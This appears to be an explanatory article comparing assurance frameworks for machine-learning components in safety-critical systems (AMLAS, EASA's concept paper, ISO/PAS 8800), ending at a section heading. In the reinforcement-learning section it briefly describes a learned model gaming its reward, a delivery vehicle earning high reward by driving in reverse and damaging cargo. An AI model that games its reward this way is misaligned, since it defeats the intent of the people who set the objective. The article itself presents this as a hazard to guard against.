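# Assurance frameworks for machine learning in safety-critical systems: AMLAS, EASA's guidance and ISO/PAS 8800 compared

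## Why conventional software assurance does not fit learned components

Software assurance is the work of giving regulators, customers and the public good reason to believe that a program will not contribute to an accident. Standards for aircraft, cars, medical devices and nuclear plants set out what developers must do and what records they must keep before anyone relies on the software. Engineers wrote most of these standards for hand-written programs, but many newer systems contain a machine-learning (ML) component. This consists of a part whose behaviour was learned from data and the ordinary code that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs.

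Three documents now describe the safety evidence that a learned component should have. Researchers at the University of York wrote AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in Europe, publishes its machine-learning guidance as a "concept paper". The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles. All three respond to the same difficulty, which is easiest to see by first looking at how assurance works when it succeeds.

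### How aviation assures ordinary software

American and European regulators use DO-178C, a document completed in 2011 by the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE, to approve airliner software. It consists largely of numbered objectives that state what the developer must show. The worst effect a malfunction could have determines the software's assurance level, which sets how much rigour is required and how many objectives apply. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, usually with loss of the aircraft, has 71 objectives. Level D, for software whose failure could have only minor effects, has 26, and Level E, for software with no effect on safety, has none.

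The method refines requirements into code step by step. Engineers begin with requirements on the whole system and allocate some of them to software. Developers turn those into high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. At Level C and above, they also write low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly. They then write the source code and compile it into the object code that runs on the aircraft. At each step, reviewers check the new layer against the one above it and record the links, or traces, in both directions. A reviewer can then follow any line of code back to the requirement that justifies it, and any requirement forward to its code and tests. This exposes requirements that have not been implemented and code that no requirement justifies, which may do something nobody asked for.

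Suppose a requirement states that a warning must sound when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. The programmer writes one decision with two conditions, altitude and gear position. Testers derive their tests from the requirement, then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. Level C requires statement coverage, which means that every statement has run at least once. Level B adds decision coverage, which means that every decision has come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which means that testers have shown that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough here: low with gear up (the warning sounds), low with gear down (silence), and high with gear up (silence). If a statement never runs, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

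All this work establishes less than it seems to. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, reconstructed the argument that DO-178C implies but never spells out. The argument is mainly about correctness, meaning that the high-level requirements properly refine the system requirements and the object code satisfies them. It relies on a separate safety assessment and on the system requirements to address safety. For many of the objectives, Holloway and Graydon could find no stated reason why meeting them should be enough. DO-178C therefore gives strong grounds for thinking that a program meets its requirements, provided that someone was able to state them.

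### A detector that applies the brakes

A car with automatic emergency braking may use a forward-facing camera to detect pedestrians. A single high-definition colour frame holds more than six million numbers. Ordinary code rescales the frame and evens out the light. A neural network then draws bounding boxes around what it classifies as pedestrians and gives each box a confidence score. More ordinary code removes duplicates and boxes with low scores. A tracker estimates where each person is heading, and the braking logic applies the brakes if a collision is close. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same chain from camera to brakes, but for detecting road signs.

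In this car, the ML component is the network with its pre- and post-processing (EASA's term is "AI/ML constituent"). The tracker and the braking logic are conventional software outside it. The component can miss a pedestrian, and the car does not brake. It can also report a pedestrian who is not there, and the car brakes hard on an open road with a lorry behind it. Either accident can also happen if the component detects a real pedestrian but reports them a metre to the left of their actual position.

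Whether the detector is good enough depends on where the car drives. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the stated range of conditions in which the component is meant to work. For this car, the ODD might include surfaced urban roads, rain but no snow, and speeds up to 60 km/h by day and 40 km/h at night under street lighting. EASA's definition allows the permitted range of one parameter to depend on the value of another, as the speed limit here depends on the light.

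To build the network, developers collect images and pay people to draw the correct boxes, called labels, on them. They divide the labelled images into training, validation and test sets. The learning algorithm uses the training set to adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Developers use the validation set to choose among versions and settings, such as the number of layers, and hold back the test set to measure the final network's performance. Frames from one drive look almost alike, so if some are in the training set and others in the test set, the test score will overstate how well the network performs on new drives.

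In symbols, the training set is a list of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), each x an image and each y its label. A loss function L measures how far the network's output h(x; w), with weights w, lies from the label. Training searches for weights that make the average loss small:

(1/n) · [L(h(x₁; w), y₁) + … + L(h(xₙ; w), yₙ)]

Nothing in that expression refers to a requirement.

### Where the method breaks down

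Developers can write requirements for the detector and refine them to some extent. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) starts with a requirement that the component identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. It translates this into a requirement suited to a network, that no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would hold the whole pedestrian. Another example requires the component to detect the presence of a person with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Such a figure would be unusual in a DO-178C project, where a requirement for a function such as the landing-gear warning would not specify that it work 93% of the time.

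Refinement stops below this level. A typical layer of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and replaces negative results with zero. The code for this is short, and a reviewer can trace every line to a requirement such as "compute this layer". But the network's behaviour comes from its weights, of which there may be millions, and a reviewer cannot trace a particular weight to a requirement. The only explanation for its value is that it helped to lower the average loss. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) likewise states that the DO-178 process breaks down once requirements no longer flow down to explicit lines of code.

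Treating a network's weights as configuration data under DO-178C does not solve this problem. The standard has a category, parameter data items, for values that affect a program's behaviour without being part of its code. Configuration files are the usual case, and one objective is to show that such a file is correct and complete. Weights may formally qualify, but a reviewer checks a configuration file against a document that gives the right values, and no such document exists for weights. The alternative is to verify the file together with the code that reads it, which for a detector means testing the whole network on images.

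*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues instead that traceability assumes deterministic software, in which the same input always gives the same output, and that neural networks break this assumption. This looks doubtful for the detector. Its developers freeze the weights before release, and a frozen network on suitable hardware can return the same boxes for the same frame every time. More convincingly, the paper points out that the requirements document specifies neither the training process nor the weights. Even a perfectly repeatable program can lack a design that anyone can check line by line.

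Coverage fares no better than traceability. Feed the detector one photograph of an empty car park. The network runs through the same multiplications and additions whatever the photograph shows, so this single test executes essentially every statement in its code. The replacement of negative numbers by zero is a decision, but it occurs so many times in one pass that it will almost certainly come out both ways, and with only one condition in it the Level A measure adds nothing. The detector could miss every pedestrian in the city and the coverage figure would still be 100%. (In the post-processing code, with its rules for discarding boxes, coverage keeps its usual value.)

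The measure works for hand-written code because programmers put the cases they distinguish into branches. Testers can try one value from a range that the code treats alike, plus the values at its edges, and argue that the rest will behave the same way. A network has no such ranges. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) notes that the strong nonlinearity of these models makes them powerful but also means that slight variations in the input can change the output a good deal. A correct result on one frame is therefore weaker evidence about the next frame than it would be for ordinary code.

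If the written requirements do not fix a learned component's behaviour, the training data mostly determines it. Developers use learning to recognise pedestrians because nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixel values. Paterson and colleagues describe ML development as replacing detailed software specifications with representative data sets, and Hawkins and colleagues speak of data "encoding the requirements". If the training images contain nobody in a wheelchair, the written requirement still covers all pedestrians but the data does not, and a review of documents and traces would not reveal the gap.

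Labels are also part of the specification. If a person is half hidden behind a parked van, someone has to decide whether the box should enclose the visible half or the whole body. Such choices can matter as much as the model. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which the same model's errors fell by 30% in relative terms when the labels changed. The same three specialists produced both sets of labels, the first by majority vote and the second by discussing cases until they agreed.

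Rare events make this loose kind of specification dangerous. A child running out between parked cars might appear in one training image in 100,000. That image has a weight of 1/100,000 in the average loss, so a network can fail on it and still score extremely well. Yet the image may show just the kind of accident the braking system exists to prevent. Hawkins and colleagues accept that developers are attracted to leaving requirements implicit in the data, but insist on concrete safety requirements because developers must still show that the system controls the risk from rare events.

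Nolte and colleagues, a group that includes engineers from Mercedes-Benz and the truck maker MAN, argue that machine learning causes less of the trouble than people often assume. City streets are an open environment, and no developer can foresee everything that will happen in them, so a hand-coded pedestrian detector would also have an incomplete specification. They class the definition of the input space as a problem that every automated vehicle shares, and the adequacy of the data sets and the opacity of the model as specific to AI. This explains why a careful ODD would be necessary even without a neural network. But conventional assurance still does not fit a learned detector, because a hand-coded one, even with a poor specification, would at least give reviewers rules to read and branches to test.

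EASA keeps requirements-based assurance for the system as a whole and existing guidance, such as DO-178C, for the conventional parts. It asks for new forms of assurance only for the parts that use machine learning. In the example car, the braking logic can still go through the ordinary process under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard.

### Three frameworks for the missing evidence

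One way to fill the gap is to make the reasoning explicit in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For the detector, the top-level claim might be that it finds pedestrians reliably enough for the braking function throughout its ODD. Narrower claims about the data, the model and the tests would support it, each based on records that an outsider can inspect, with the assumptions written down. Common definitions also require the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Holloway and Graydon reasonably leave those words out, because an argument that lacks these qualities is still a safety case, though a bad one. The other way, used in DO-178C, is to set a fixed list of objectives and require evidence for each.

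None of the three frameworks is binding law. AMLAS is academic guidance. EASA describes Issue 02 of its concept paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, but may invoke it in an individual certification project. The agency took comments on a proposed Issue 03 until 12 August 2026 (EASA, 2026) and has separately proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is voluntary. It may still gain some indirect legal force, because manufacturers are typically expected under product-compliance laws to follow the state of the art, and Nolte and colleagues point out that published standards can form part of it.

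| Framework | Issuer | Date | Sector | Legal force | Form of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | University of York | Version 1, February 2021 | Any sector using autonomous systems | None; guidance only | A safety case for the ML component |
| EASA concept paper | EASA | Issue 02, March 2024 | Civil aviation | Not binding; EASA may apply it to a particular project | Evidence against numbered objectives |
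| ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO | December 2024 | Series-production road vehicles, except mopeds | Voluntary | An argument, with evidence, that no unreasonable risk remains |

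## AMLAS: a safety case built in six stages

Paterson and colleagues, who developed AMLAS at York, separate safety claims from claims about reliability or performance because a safety claim makes sense only for a particular system, environment and set of hazards. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses one person in a thousand. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the car uses the detections, where it drives, and whether a radar or a human driver would notice the person anyway. The developer must therefore argue explicitly why this component is safe enough in this system.

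When the University of York announced AMLAS in *New process to help tech firms develop safer AI*, it described the rules for autonomous technologies as a grey area and said that existing standards often lacked detail. This gave York another reason to ask developers for a safety argument, since they cannot simply show compliance with good practice that nobody has agreed on.

AMLAS combines a process that runs alongside development with a set of argument templates. It mainly addresses models that learn from labelled examples (supervised learning) and stop learning before release. Large language models are outside its main focus.

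### How an argument pattern works

The blank arguments, or patterns, use Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing a safety case as a tree, from the main claim down to the evidence. In the tree, a strategy explains how narrower claims support a broader one, and context specifies what a claim refers to, such as a particular data set. Assumptions and justifications appear at the side. The developer fills in the blanks with details from the project.

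For the pedestrian detector, AMLAS's verification pattern might look like this once a developer has filled it in:

- Claim: the network detects anyone present in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93.
  - Strategy: argue from tests on images that the developers never saw. (Justification: why tests are enough here without a mathematical proof.)
    - Claim: the verification work was independent of development. Evidence: the verification log.
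    - Claim: the network meets the requirement on the verification images. Context: the verification data set.
      - Claim: measured accuracy is at least 0.93. Evidence: the test results.
      - Claim: the images are sufficient to test this requirement in the ODD. Evidence: a written justification of the data.
      - Claim: the test computer is similar enough to the one in the car. Evidence: for the developer to supply.

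A reviewer who accepts the measured accuracy can still challenge the choice of images or the test computer. An ordinary test report might not mention either. AMLAS gives no further guidance on the claim about the test computer, so the developer has to work out that branch of the argument without help. A completed pattern can also be wrong. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not apply can be dangerous, and they offer patterns partly to control that risk.

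### From a hazard to a number

The work has six stages, and each ends with a completed argument pattern. In the 2021 guidance, Hawkins and colleagues label 34 items with letters: six blank patterns, the six arguments made by completing them, and 22 documents, data sets and other products, including the model itself.

| Stage | Inputs | Products | Pattern and completed argument |
|---|---|---|---|
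| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements (A); descriptions of the environment (B), system (C) and ML component (D) | Safety requirements allocated to the component (E) | F, G |
| 2. Safety requirements | E | ML safety requirements (H); validation results (J) | I, K |
| 3. Data management | H | Data requirements (L) and their justification (M); development, internal test and verification data (N, O, P); data generation log (Q); validation results (S) | R, T |
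| 4. Model learning | H, N, O | Model development log (U); model (V); internal test results (X) | W, Y |
| 5. Model verification | H, P, V | Verification results (Z); verification log (AA) | BB, CC |
| 6. Model deployment | A, B, C, V; operational scenarios (EE) | Erroneous behaviour log (DD); integration test results (FF) | GG, HH |

In scoping, engineers start from the hazard analysis of the whole car and work out how much the ML component must contribute to safety. The component may get a lighter requirement if a conventional radar function also detects people or if a human can step in, though engineers must allow for people trusting automation too readily. The top claim of the scoping pattern is that the component satisfies its allocated requirements in the defined environment. The pattern also states the assumption that the system safety process identified those requirements correctly.

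Paterson and colleagues use a stop-sign detector to show how engineers can derive the numbers. The hazard is a car that misses a sign and drives into a junction. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They estimate how many signs the car will meet in that distance, which gives a tolerable chance of missing any one sign. Then they consider how many camera frames will show each sign, how the car combines those frames, and how much distance it needs to stop.

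The result is three requirements on the component. When a stop sign on the planned path is within 80 metres, the component must detect it in its correct location in 95% of frames. The probability of reporting a sign that does not exist must be below 1% in each frame. The component must also place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

These figures are less lax than they look because the rest of the car can compensate for some of the detector's errors. At 50 km/h, the car takes just under six seconds to cover 80 metres, so a camera recording 30 frames a second gives the detector about 170 chances to spot the sign. At the same frame rate, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce a phantom sign every three seconds or so, which the decision logic must discard. How well that logic works also depends on how errors cluster. A car could meet the 95% figure on average and still have its camera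 blinded by low sun for 50 frames in a row, just when it needs to detect a sign.

Stage 2 turns these requirements into measures suited to a model. Hawkins and colleagues require at least one requirement for performance and one for robustness. For the stop-sign detector, the performance requirement is a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real signs the detector finds, the share of its detections that are real, and how well its boxes overlap the correct ones. The robustness requirement is that the score holds across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light and sign damage, and with up to half of the sign hidden. Experts then review the requirements, or engineers simulate a system that meets them, to check that the requirements would deliver the intended safety.

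This translation is the weakest step in the example. Paterson and colleagues propose to show that box overlaps poor enough to fail the precision limit also fail the 1.2-metre limit. The safety argument requires the converse, that every position error above 1.2 metres counts as a failure in the score. Otherwise the detector could pass while putting signs in the wrong place. Mean average precision also averages over many detections, so a score of 0.90 does not guarantee detection in 95% of frames. Paterson and colleagues list the definition of precise metrics as an open question. Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, caution that traditional approaches to safety requirements may not apply well to machine learning.

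### From data to deployment

In stage 3, the team derives data requirements from the ML safety requirements, under the headings of relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. It then assembles three data sets. The development data and internal test data serve as the usual training, validation and test sets. The people who gather the verification data look for realistic situations that could make the model fail, such as a half-hidden pedestrian in fog at dusk. Developers must not see the verification data, because a network can learn to handle one image without improving on the kind of situation it came from. For the data pattern, the team must support the claims that the data requirements are adequate and that all three sets meet them. It must justify any shortfall in writing.

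Stage 4, model learning, may produce several candidate models that all meet the requirements. For example, one may miss fewer pedestrians while another causes less unnecessary braking. The team chooses a compromise and records its reasons in the development log. The log and the internal test results together must support claims about the type of model, its parameters and the development process.

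In stage 5, every ML safety requirement needs at least one verification activity, either tests on the hidden data or a mathematical proof that the network has a stated property. The required separation between verifiers and developers depends on how critical the model is, and for some models may mean separate teams or organisations. The verification log records the tests and the steps that kept the data hidden.

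In Stage 6, the team integrates the model into the car. York has reworked this stage since 2021. In the original version, the team predicts the model's errors, lists them in an erroneous behaviour log and argues that the system can tolerate them. If a van hides a pedestrian for a few frames, the car can treat the person as still there. The team must also arrange for its assumptions to be monitored. For example, a car with a detector meant only for daylight could hand control back to the driver when the light fades.

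The 2025 version replaces that log with a list of deployment assumptions. Paterson and colleagues imagine developers training a model with one software library and converting it to a lighter one for the car's computer. The conversion stores the weights at lower precision, which may make detection worse, so engineers repeat the verification tests on the car's hardware. The deployment pattern now relies on checks of the platform, integration tests and a process for handling broken assumptions throughout the system's life.

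Teams will often have to return to earlier stages. If internal tests show that the detector does badly in bright sunlight, developers may go back to stage 3 for more sunlit images. If the model fails verification, they may need a new model, new data or a changed requirement. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know how to change a model to fix a problem found in testing, though the development log may offer clues. Developers also learn something about the hidden verification images from each failure, so a team that repeats verification many times will need new images.

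### SACE and the rest of the system

An AMLAS safety case assumes that the component was given the right requirements. York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) is meant to justify that assumption. It sets out eight stages for a whole autonomous system. Engineers define the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios and write a safe operating concept, which specifies how the system must behave to control those hazards. They then derive safety requirements, assure the design, manage hazardous failures, deal with operation outside the intended context and verify the system.

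SACE's top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, inside and outside its defined context. The process works down from this claim to requirements for subsystems, and AMLAS covers any component that uses machine learning. Richard Hawkins, who co-wrote both documents, explained in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance* that the component's safety case fits into the system's. But SACE assumes an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe". People may tolerate different risks from a machine than from a human operator, and neither document specifies how much risk is acceptable.

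Others have since built on this work. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) draws on SACE for railway systems still at the concept stage. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) offers a broader argument about the whole system.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from a reward signal, usually in a simulator, so stage 3 has no fixed data set to assess. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, July 2025) adapts AMLAS to this case under the name AMLAS-RL. The team writes a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan instead of assembling three data sets, and developers do not see the verification plan. The development log must include the reward function, because a model may earn high rewards while behaving badly. For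 example, a delivery vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse and damage its cargo.

Imrie and colleagues tried the process on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach its goal before its energy ran out, limit its time in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. Verifiers ran general tests and a targeted set in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle. They also built a simplified mathematical model from 5,000 further trials and used it to calculate the same measures.

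| Test | Reached the goal | Average time steps in unsafe zones | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | At least 60% | No more than 20 (a limit, not an average) | At most 10% |
| Internal, 1,000 trials | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| General verification, 500 trials | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Targeted verification, 250 trials | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Mathematical model | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

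The vehicle failed two requirements in the targeted tests, which revealed a weakness that the general tests had missed, so Imrie and colleagues advise a return to stage 3. The evidence that the vehicle met other requirements is less convincing. An average of 15.94 time steps cannot show that no mission exceeded 20, and in 1,000 trials chance alone could move a 60.2% success rate by about three percentage points either way. The published formulas for the mathematical model also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. The results suggest that the mistake is in the write-up, but the justification of formal properties that AMLAS requires should catch such errors.

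### Uptake and validation

The use of AMLAS is most clearly documented in healthcare. Paterson and colleagues describe applying it to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. The scoping and safety requirements stages proved especially difficult. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to define unsafe treatment together and work out how the model could contribute to it. England's National Health Service has a companion document, *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, for teams that apply the method in medicine.

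In aerospace, researchers applied all six stages to a satellite system that detects wildfires. Their argument dealt with two hazards, a missed emergency and a false alarm. On the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page, Murray Ireland of the space company Craft Prospect describes this work as a simulated mission. The main automotive case is SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for pedestrians. For defence, Paterson and colleagues point to guidance from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that AMLAS supported. The guidance shows that AMLAS has influenced policy, but it is not a worked safety case.

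Hawkins and colleagues promised in 2021 to validate the process through case studies. These now show that teams can follow it and produce a complete argument, and the 2025 account of the method by Paterson and colleagues passed peer review. Neither the case studies nor the peer review measured whether systems built with AMLAS fail less often. AMLAS authors also took part in the sepsis and wildfire studies, so SMIRK is the only independent use case of the three on the Centre's page. Paterson and colleagues claim only "some evidence of applicability", mostly for supervised learning, and are still evaluating how well the method produces a clear safety case.

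### The focus on development time

Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, propose their own framework in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*. They consider AMLAS's evidence complex and expensive to produce, and find that the process depends largely on manual work, with few supporting tools. York does offer a prototype tool for Microsoft Visio that assembles the safety case as the user works through the activities, but it dates from May 2022.

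Their more serious objection is that AMLAS concentrates on development and does not fully address systems that learn or adapt in operation. Stage 6 partly addresses this. Paterson and colleagues call for online monitoring, which compares the component's performance in use with its safety requirements and triggers a fallback if necessary, and offline monitoring, which looks for changes that make the requirements themselves out of date. Deployment of an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed a hazard that its designers had not foreseen. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue, so the team reopened its hazard analysis.

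This works for a frozen model that developers update from time to time, since they must repeat stage 6 for every update. If a model keeps learning on the road, its weights soon differ from those the verifiers tested. Paterson and colleagues leave continuous assurance to future work. SACE's top claim covers the system's whole life, but SACE gives limited help here because its activities end before deployment and it excludes operational safety management. It does require engineers to plan, before release, how the system will recognise that it is leaving its intended context and how it will then minimise risk.

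## EASA's guidance: numbered objectives scaled to criticality

Developers who use AMLAS write a safety argument to suit their own system. EASA specifies in advance what every applicant should show, and it may have to judge systems as different as a landing aid for pilots, a tool for spacing aircraft on approach and a radar that spots birds near a runway. It wrote its concept paper partly to show companies early what it is likely to expect when they apply for approval.

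EASA explained its approach to a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026. EASA (2026) calls proportionality a cornerstone, meaning that the assurance effort should match both the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. For example, an organisation's AI tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently checks everything it produces. EASA also suggests questions regulators could ask applicants, such as which uses are prohibited and how the company will notice if performance declines. It thinks other countries may gain more from common questions and terms than from copying one regulator's model.

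SACE does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Under EASA's guidance, a system with an ML component should carry no more risk than an equivalent traditional one. The agency can then keep aviation's rule that more severe failures must be less probable. The comparison is less useful when no traditional system does the same job.

### Objectives and means of compliance

The tables in Issue 02 list 130 objectives, most of them a sentence or two on what "the applicant should" do. For many objectives, EASA adds means of compliance, which it calls "anticipated" because it expects to complete them as research, certification projects and industry standards progress.

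Under SA-01, for example, the applicant should assess the safety of the system and address any risk that machine learning adds. The objective is one sentence long, but nine anticipated means of compliance follow it. One of EASA's use cases is a system that uses a camera to find the runway and guide the pilot towards it. Engineers would assign an assurance level, choose performance measures and list the ways the component could fail, such as reporting a runway where there is only a road. They would also plan for images from outside the ODD. EASA notes that a monitor for such inputs can be fairly simple when the input is a short table of numbers, but much more complicated when it is an image.

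The engineers must also sort the sources of uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. If the training images include no snow-covered runways, nobody knows how the network will handle one, and adding such images would help. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, and some of it will remain however many images the team collects. EASA deals with epistemic uncertainty through its objectives on data and learning. Engineers should reduce aleatory uncertainty as far as is practical and assess how the remainder could affect the whole system.

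A numbered list also makes gaps easy to find. In *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, Guillaume Brat of NASA compared each objective in a 2021 draft of the first edition with NASA's own tools and research. Brat listed nothing for seven consecutive data objectives, on topics such as labelling and preparing data. NASA's tool for writing formal requirements would have needed an extension to handle probabilities. Brat also asked whether two objectives about performance metrics were duplicates. Issue 02 covers these metrics under SA-01.

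### The four building blocks

EASA groups the objectives into four "building blocks":

- **Trustworthiness analysis** establishes what the system is for and who will use it, then assesses its safety, security and ethics.
- **AI assurance** covers the development of the ML component, explanations for engineers and investigators, and the recording of data in service.
- **Human factors for AI** deals with the people who operate the system, including the explanations they receive and how they share tasks with it.
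- **Safety risk mitigation** adds protection where the evidence from AI assurance and human factors leaves too much risk.

The trustworthiness analysis always applies in full. EASA adjusts the depth of the other three to the application. The prefix of each objective shows its family:

| Prefix | Number | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| CO | 6 | Users, tasks, operating conditions and functions of the system |
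| CL | 1 | Classification by AI Level |
| SA | 3 | Safety assessment, before and after entry into service |
| IS | 3 | Information security |
| ET | 8 | Ethics, including data protection, loss of skills and environmental impact |
| DA | 10 | Planning, requirements, the ODD and the component's architecture |
| DM | 9 | Collecting, labelling, preparing, dividing and checking data |
| LM | 16 | Choosing, training and verifying the model |
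| IMP | 12 | Turning the trained model into software or hardware and verifying it again |
| CM | 1 | Version control, change control and archiving |
| QA | 1 | Quality assurance of the development process |
| RU | 3 | Reuse of trained models, including off-the-shelf ones |
| SU | 2 | Surrogate models, which stand in for a reference model |
| EXP | 19 | Explanations, monitoring and data recording |
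| HF | 34 | Teamwork, speech and gesture interfaces, user errors and system failures |
| SRM | 2 | Extra protection against the remaining risk |

The total is well above the 71 objectives for Level A software under DO-178C, but the two lists differ in scope. DO-178C covers only software, and many of EASA's human-factors objectives apply only to certain designs. Seven, for instance, apply only if the user speaks to the system in natural language.

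EASA accepts that an applicant may not be able to open the "black box" far enough to satisfy every objective on learning and explainability, and the two SRM objectives address the gaps that remain. Under SRM-01, the applicant decides whether those gaps leave too much risk. If they do, SRM-02 calls for another layer of protection, such as a monitor that checks the component's output and switches to a conventional backup. Applicants can use this protection when nobody yet knows how to meet an objective fully, but not to make up for an incomplete safety, security or ethics assessment. The protection also depends on an adequate backup, which may not exist if the developer chose machine learning because conventional methods had failed.

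### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA's AI assurance centres on what it calls learning assurance, the planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting component should meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance", work on new data and be sufficiently robust. This definition allows a component to be wrong sometimes, provided that the applicant has stated how often and shown that the system can tolerate it.

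*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) traces the term "learning assurance" to EASA's first AI roadmap. EASA then developed the idea with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up working on an autonomous autopilot, and they published the 104-page *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* in March 2020. EASA described the study as a first major step in defining learning assurance and adopted its W-shaped development cycle. Daedalean had a commercial interest in a workable route to certification. The study also relied on certain assumptions and a specific use case, so EASA planned to generalise and add to the results before turning them into guidance.

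Engineers traditionally draw development as a V. The left side runs down from system requirements to detailed design and code. The right side runs back up through tests of larger and larger parts, each checked against the requirements at the same height. Learning assurance turns the V into a W because developers verify the model twice, once after training and again after preparing it for the aircraft. For the runway finder, the work would go roughly as follows:

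1. The team writes requirements for the component, defines its ODD and states what the data must be like (DA-02 to DA-05). It then checks that these requirements are right (DA-07).
2. It collects and labels images of runways, prepares them and divides them into training, validation and test sets (DM-01 to DM-07).
3. It chooses a type of network and a learning algorithm, then trains the model (LM-01 to LM-08).
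4. It verifies the trained model. This is the middle peak of the W (LM-09 to LM-16).
5. It converts the model into a form that will run on the aircraft's computer (IMP-01 to IMP-07).
6. It verifies the converted model, which EASA calls the inference model, and integrates it into the component (IMP-08 to IMP-12).
7. It confirms that the ODD and the data sets were appropriate (DM-08) and that the component meets the requirements it started with (DA-10).

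The second round of verification largely repeats the first. The team measures performance under LM-09 and again under IMP-08. It checks stability under LM-12 and IMP-09, and robustness under LM-13 and IMP-10. As in York's 2025 version of AMLAS, the repetition can catch any harm done by converting the model. The aircraft's hardware may behave differently from the computers used for training, so the team also assesses the differences under IMP-07.

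EASA draws a dotted line across the W diagram. In its *MLEAP Final Report*, which presents research on practical methods for approving machine learning, the system level is above the line and the AI level is below it. Traditional development assurance still applies above the line. Developers of conventional components follow the ordinary V in parallel, and the two processes meet when engineers integrate the system.

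A later step can lead the team to revise an earlier one. For example, if training shows that the network performs poorly when vibration blurs the image beyond a certain point, the team may narrow the ODD to exclude such images. This creates a requirement that nobody had written at system level, which EASA calls a derived requirement. Under DA-08 and DA-09, the applicant should pass derived requirements to the engineers responsible for the system and its safety assessment, and show that someone has considered their effects. These engineers can then use what the team learned during training, even though the weights themselves remain untraceable.

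### AI Levels: how much authority the system has

Under CL-01, the applicant assigns an AI Level, which describes how the system shares decisions and actions with its user. EASA adapted the scheme from a paper on automation published in 2000, which distinguishes between gathering information, analysing it, making a decision and carrying it out.

| AI Level | What the system does | User's authority | Example |
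|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Organising incoming data for a pilot |
| 1B | Supports the user's choice between options | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency |
| 2A | Carries out decisions under the user's direction | Full | Continuing a landing or going around, with the pilot able to override it |
| 2B | Makes some decisions itself and shares tasks with the user | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
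| 3A | Makes and carries out decisions, with a person stepping in when alerted | Limited | Drones in a fleet that one operator supervises |
| 3B | Makes and carries out decisions with no user involved | Not applicable | None given |

The AI Level reflects the most the system can do, so it stays the same throughout a flight even if the amount of automation changes. Applicants should consider the user's overall task when they classify a system, because an internal function that nobody is meant to supervise could otherwise push the system into too high a level.

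The boundary between Levels 1 and 2 is somewhat unclear. EASA says in one passage that the user carries out all actions at Level 1, but in another it allows a Level 1 system to carry out some actions automatically. Level 2A also includes systems that automatically carry out the user's decisions. If a pilot accepts a suggested frequency and the radio then tunes itself, the system could arguably belong in either 1B or 2A. EASA's rule for doubtful cases is to assume the higher level.

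EASA treats authority and criticality as largely separate and uses both to decide which objectives apply, because a system with a low AI Level can still pose a high risk. For example, a Level 1A display that shows a pilot the wrong altitude could contribute to a fatal accident even though it makes no decisions.

Issue 02 covers only Levels 1 and 2. The proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to Level 3. EASA's 2026 conference paper also lists a Level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information without interacting with a user or affecting decisions.

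### How the tables adjust the objectives

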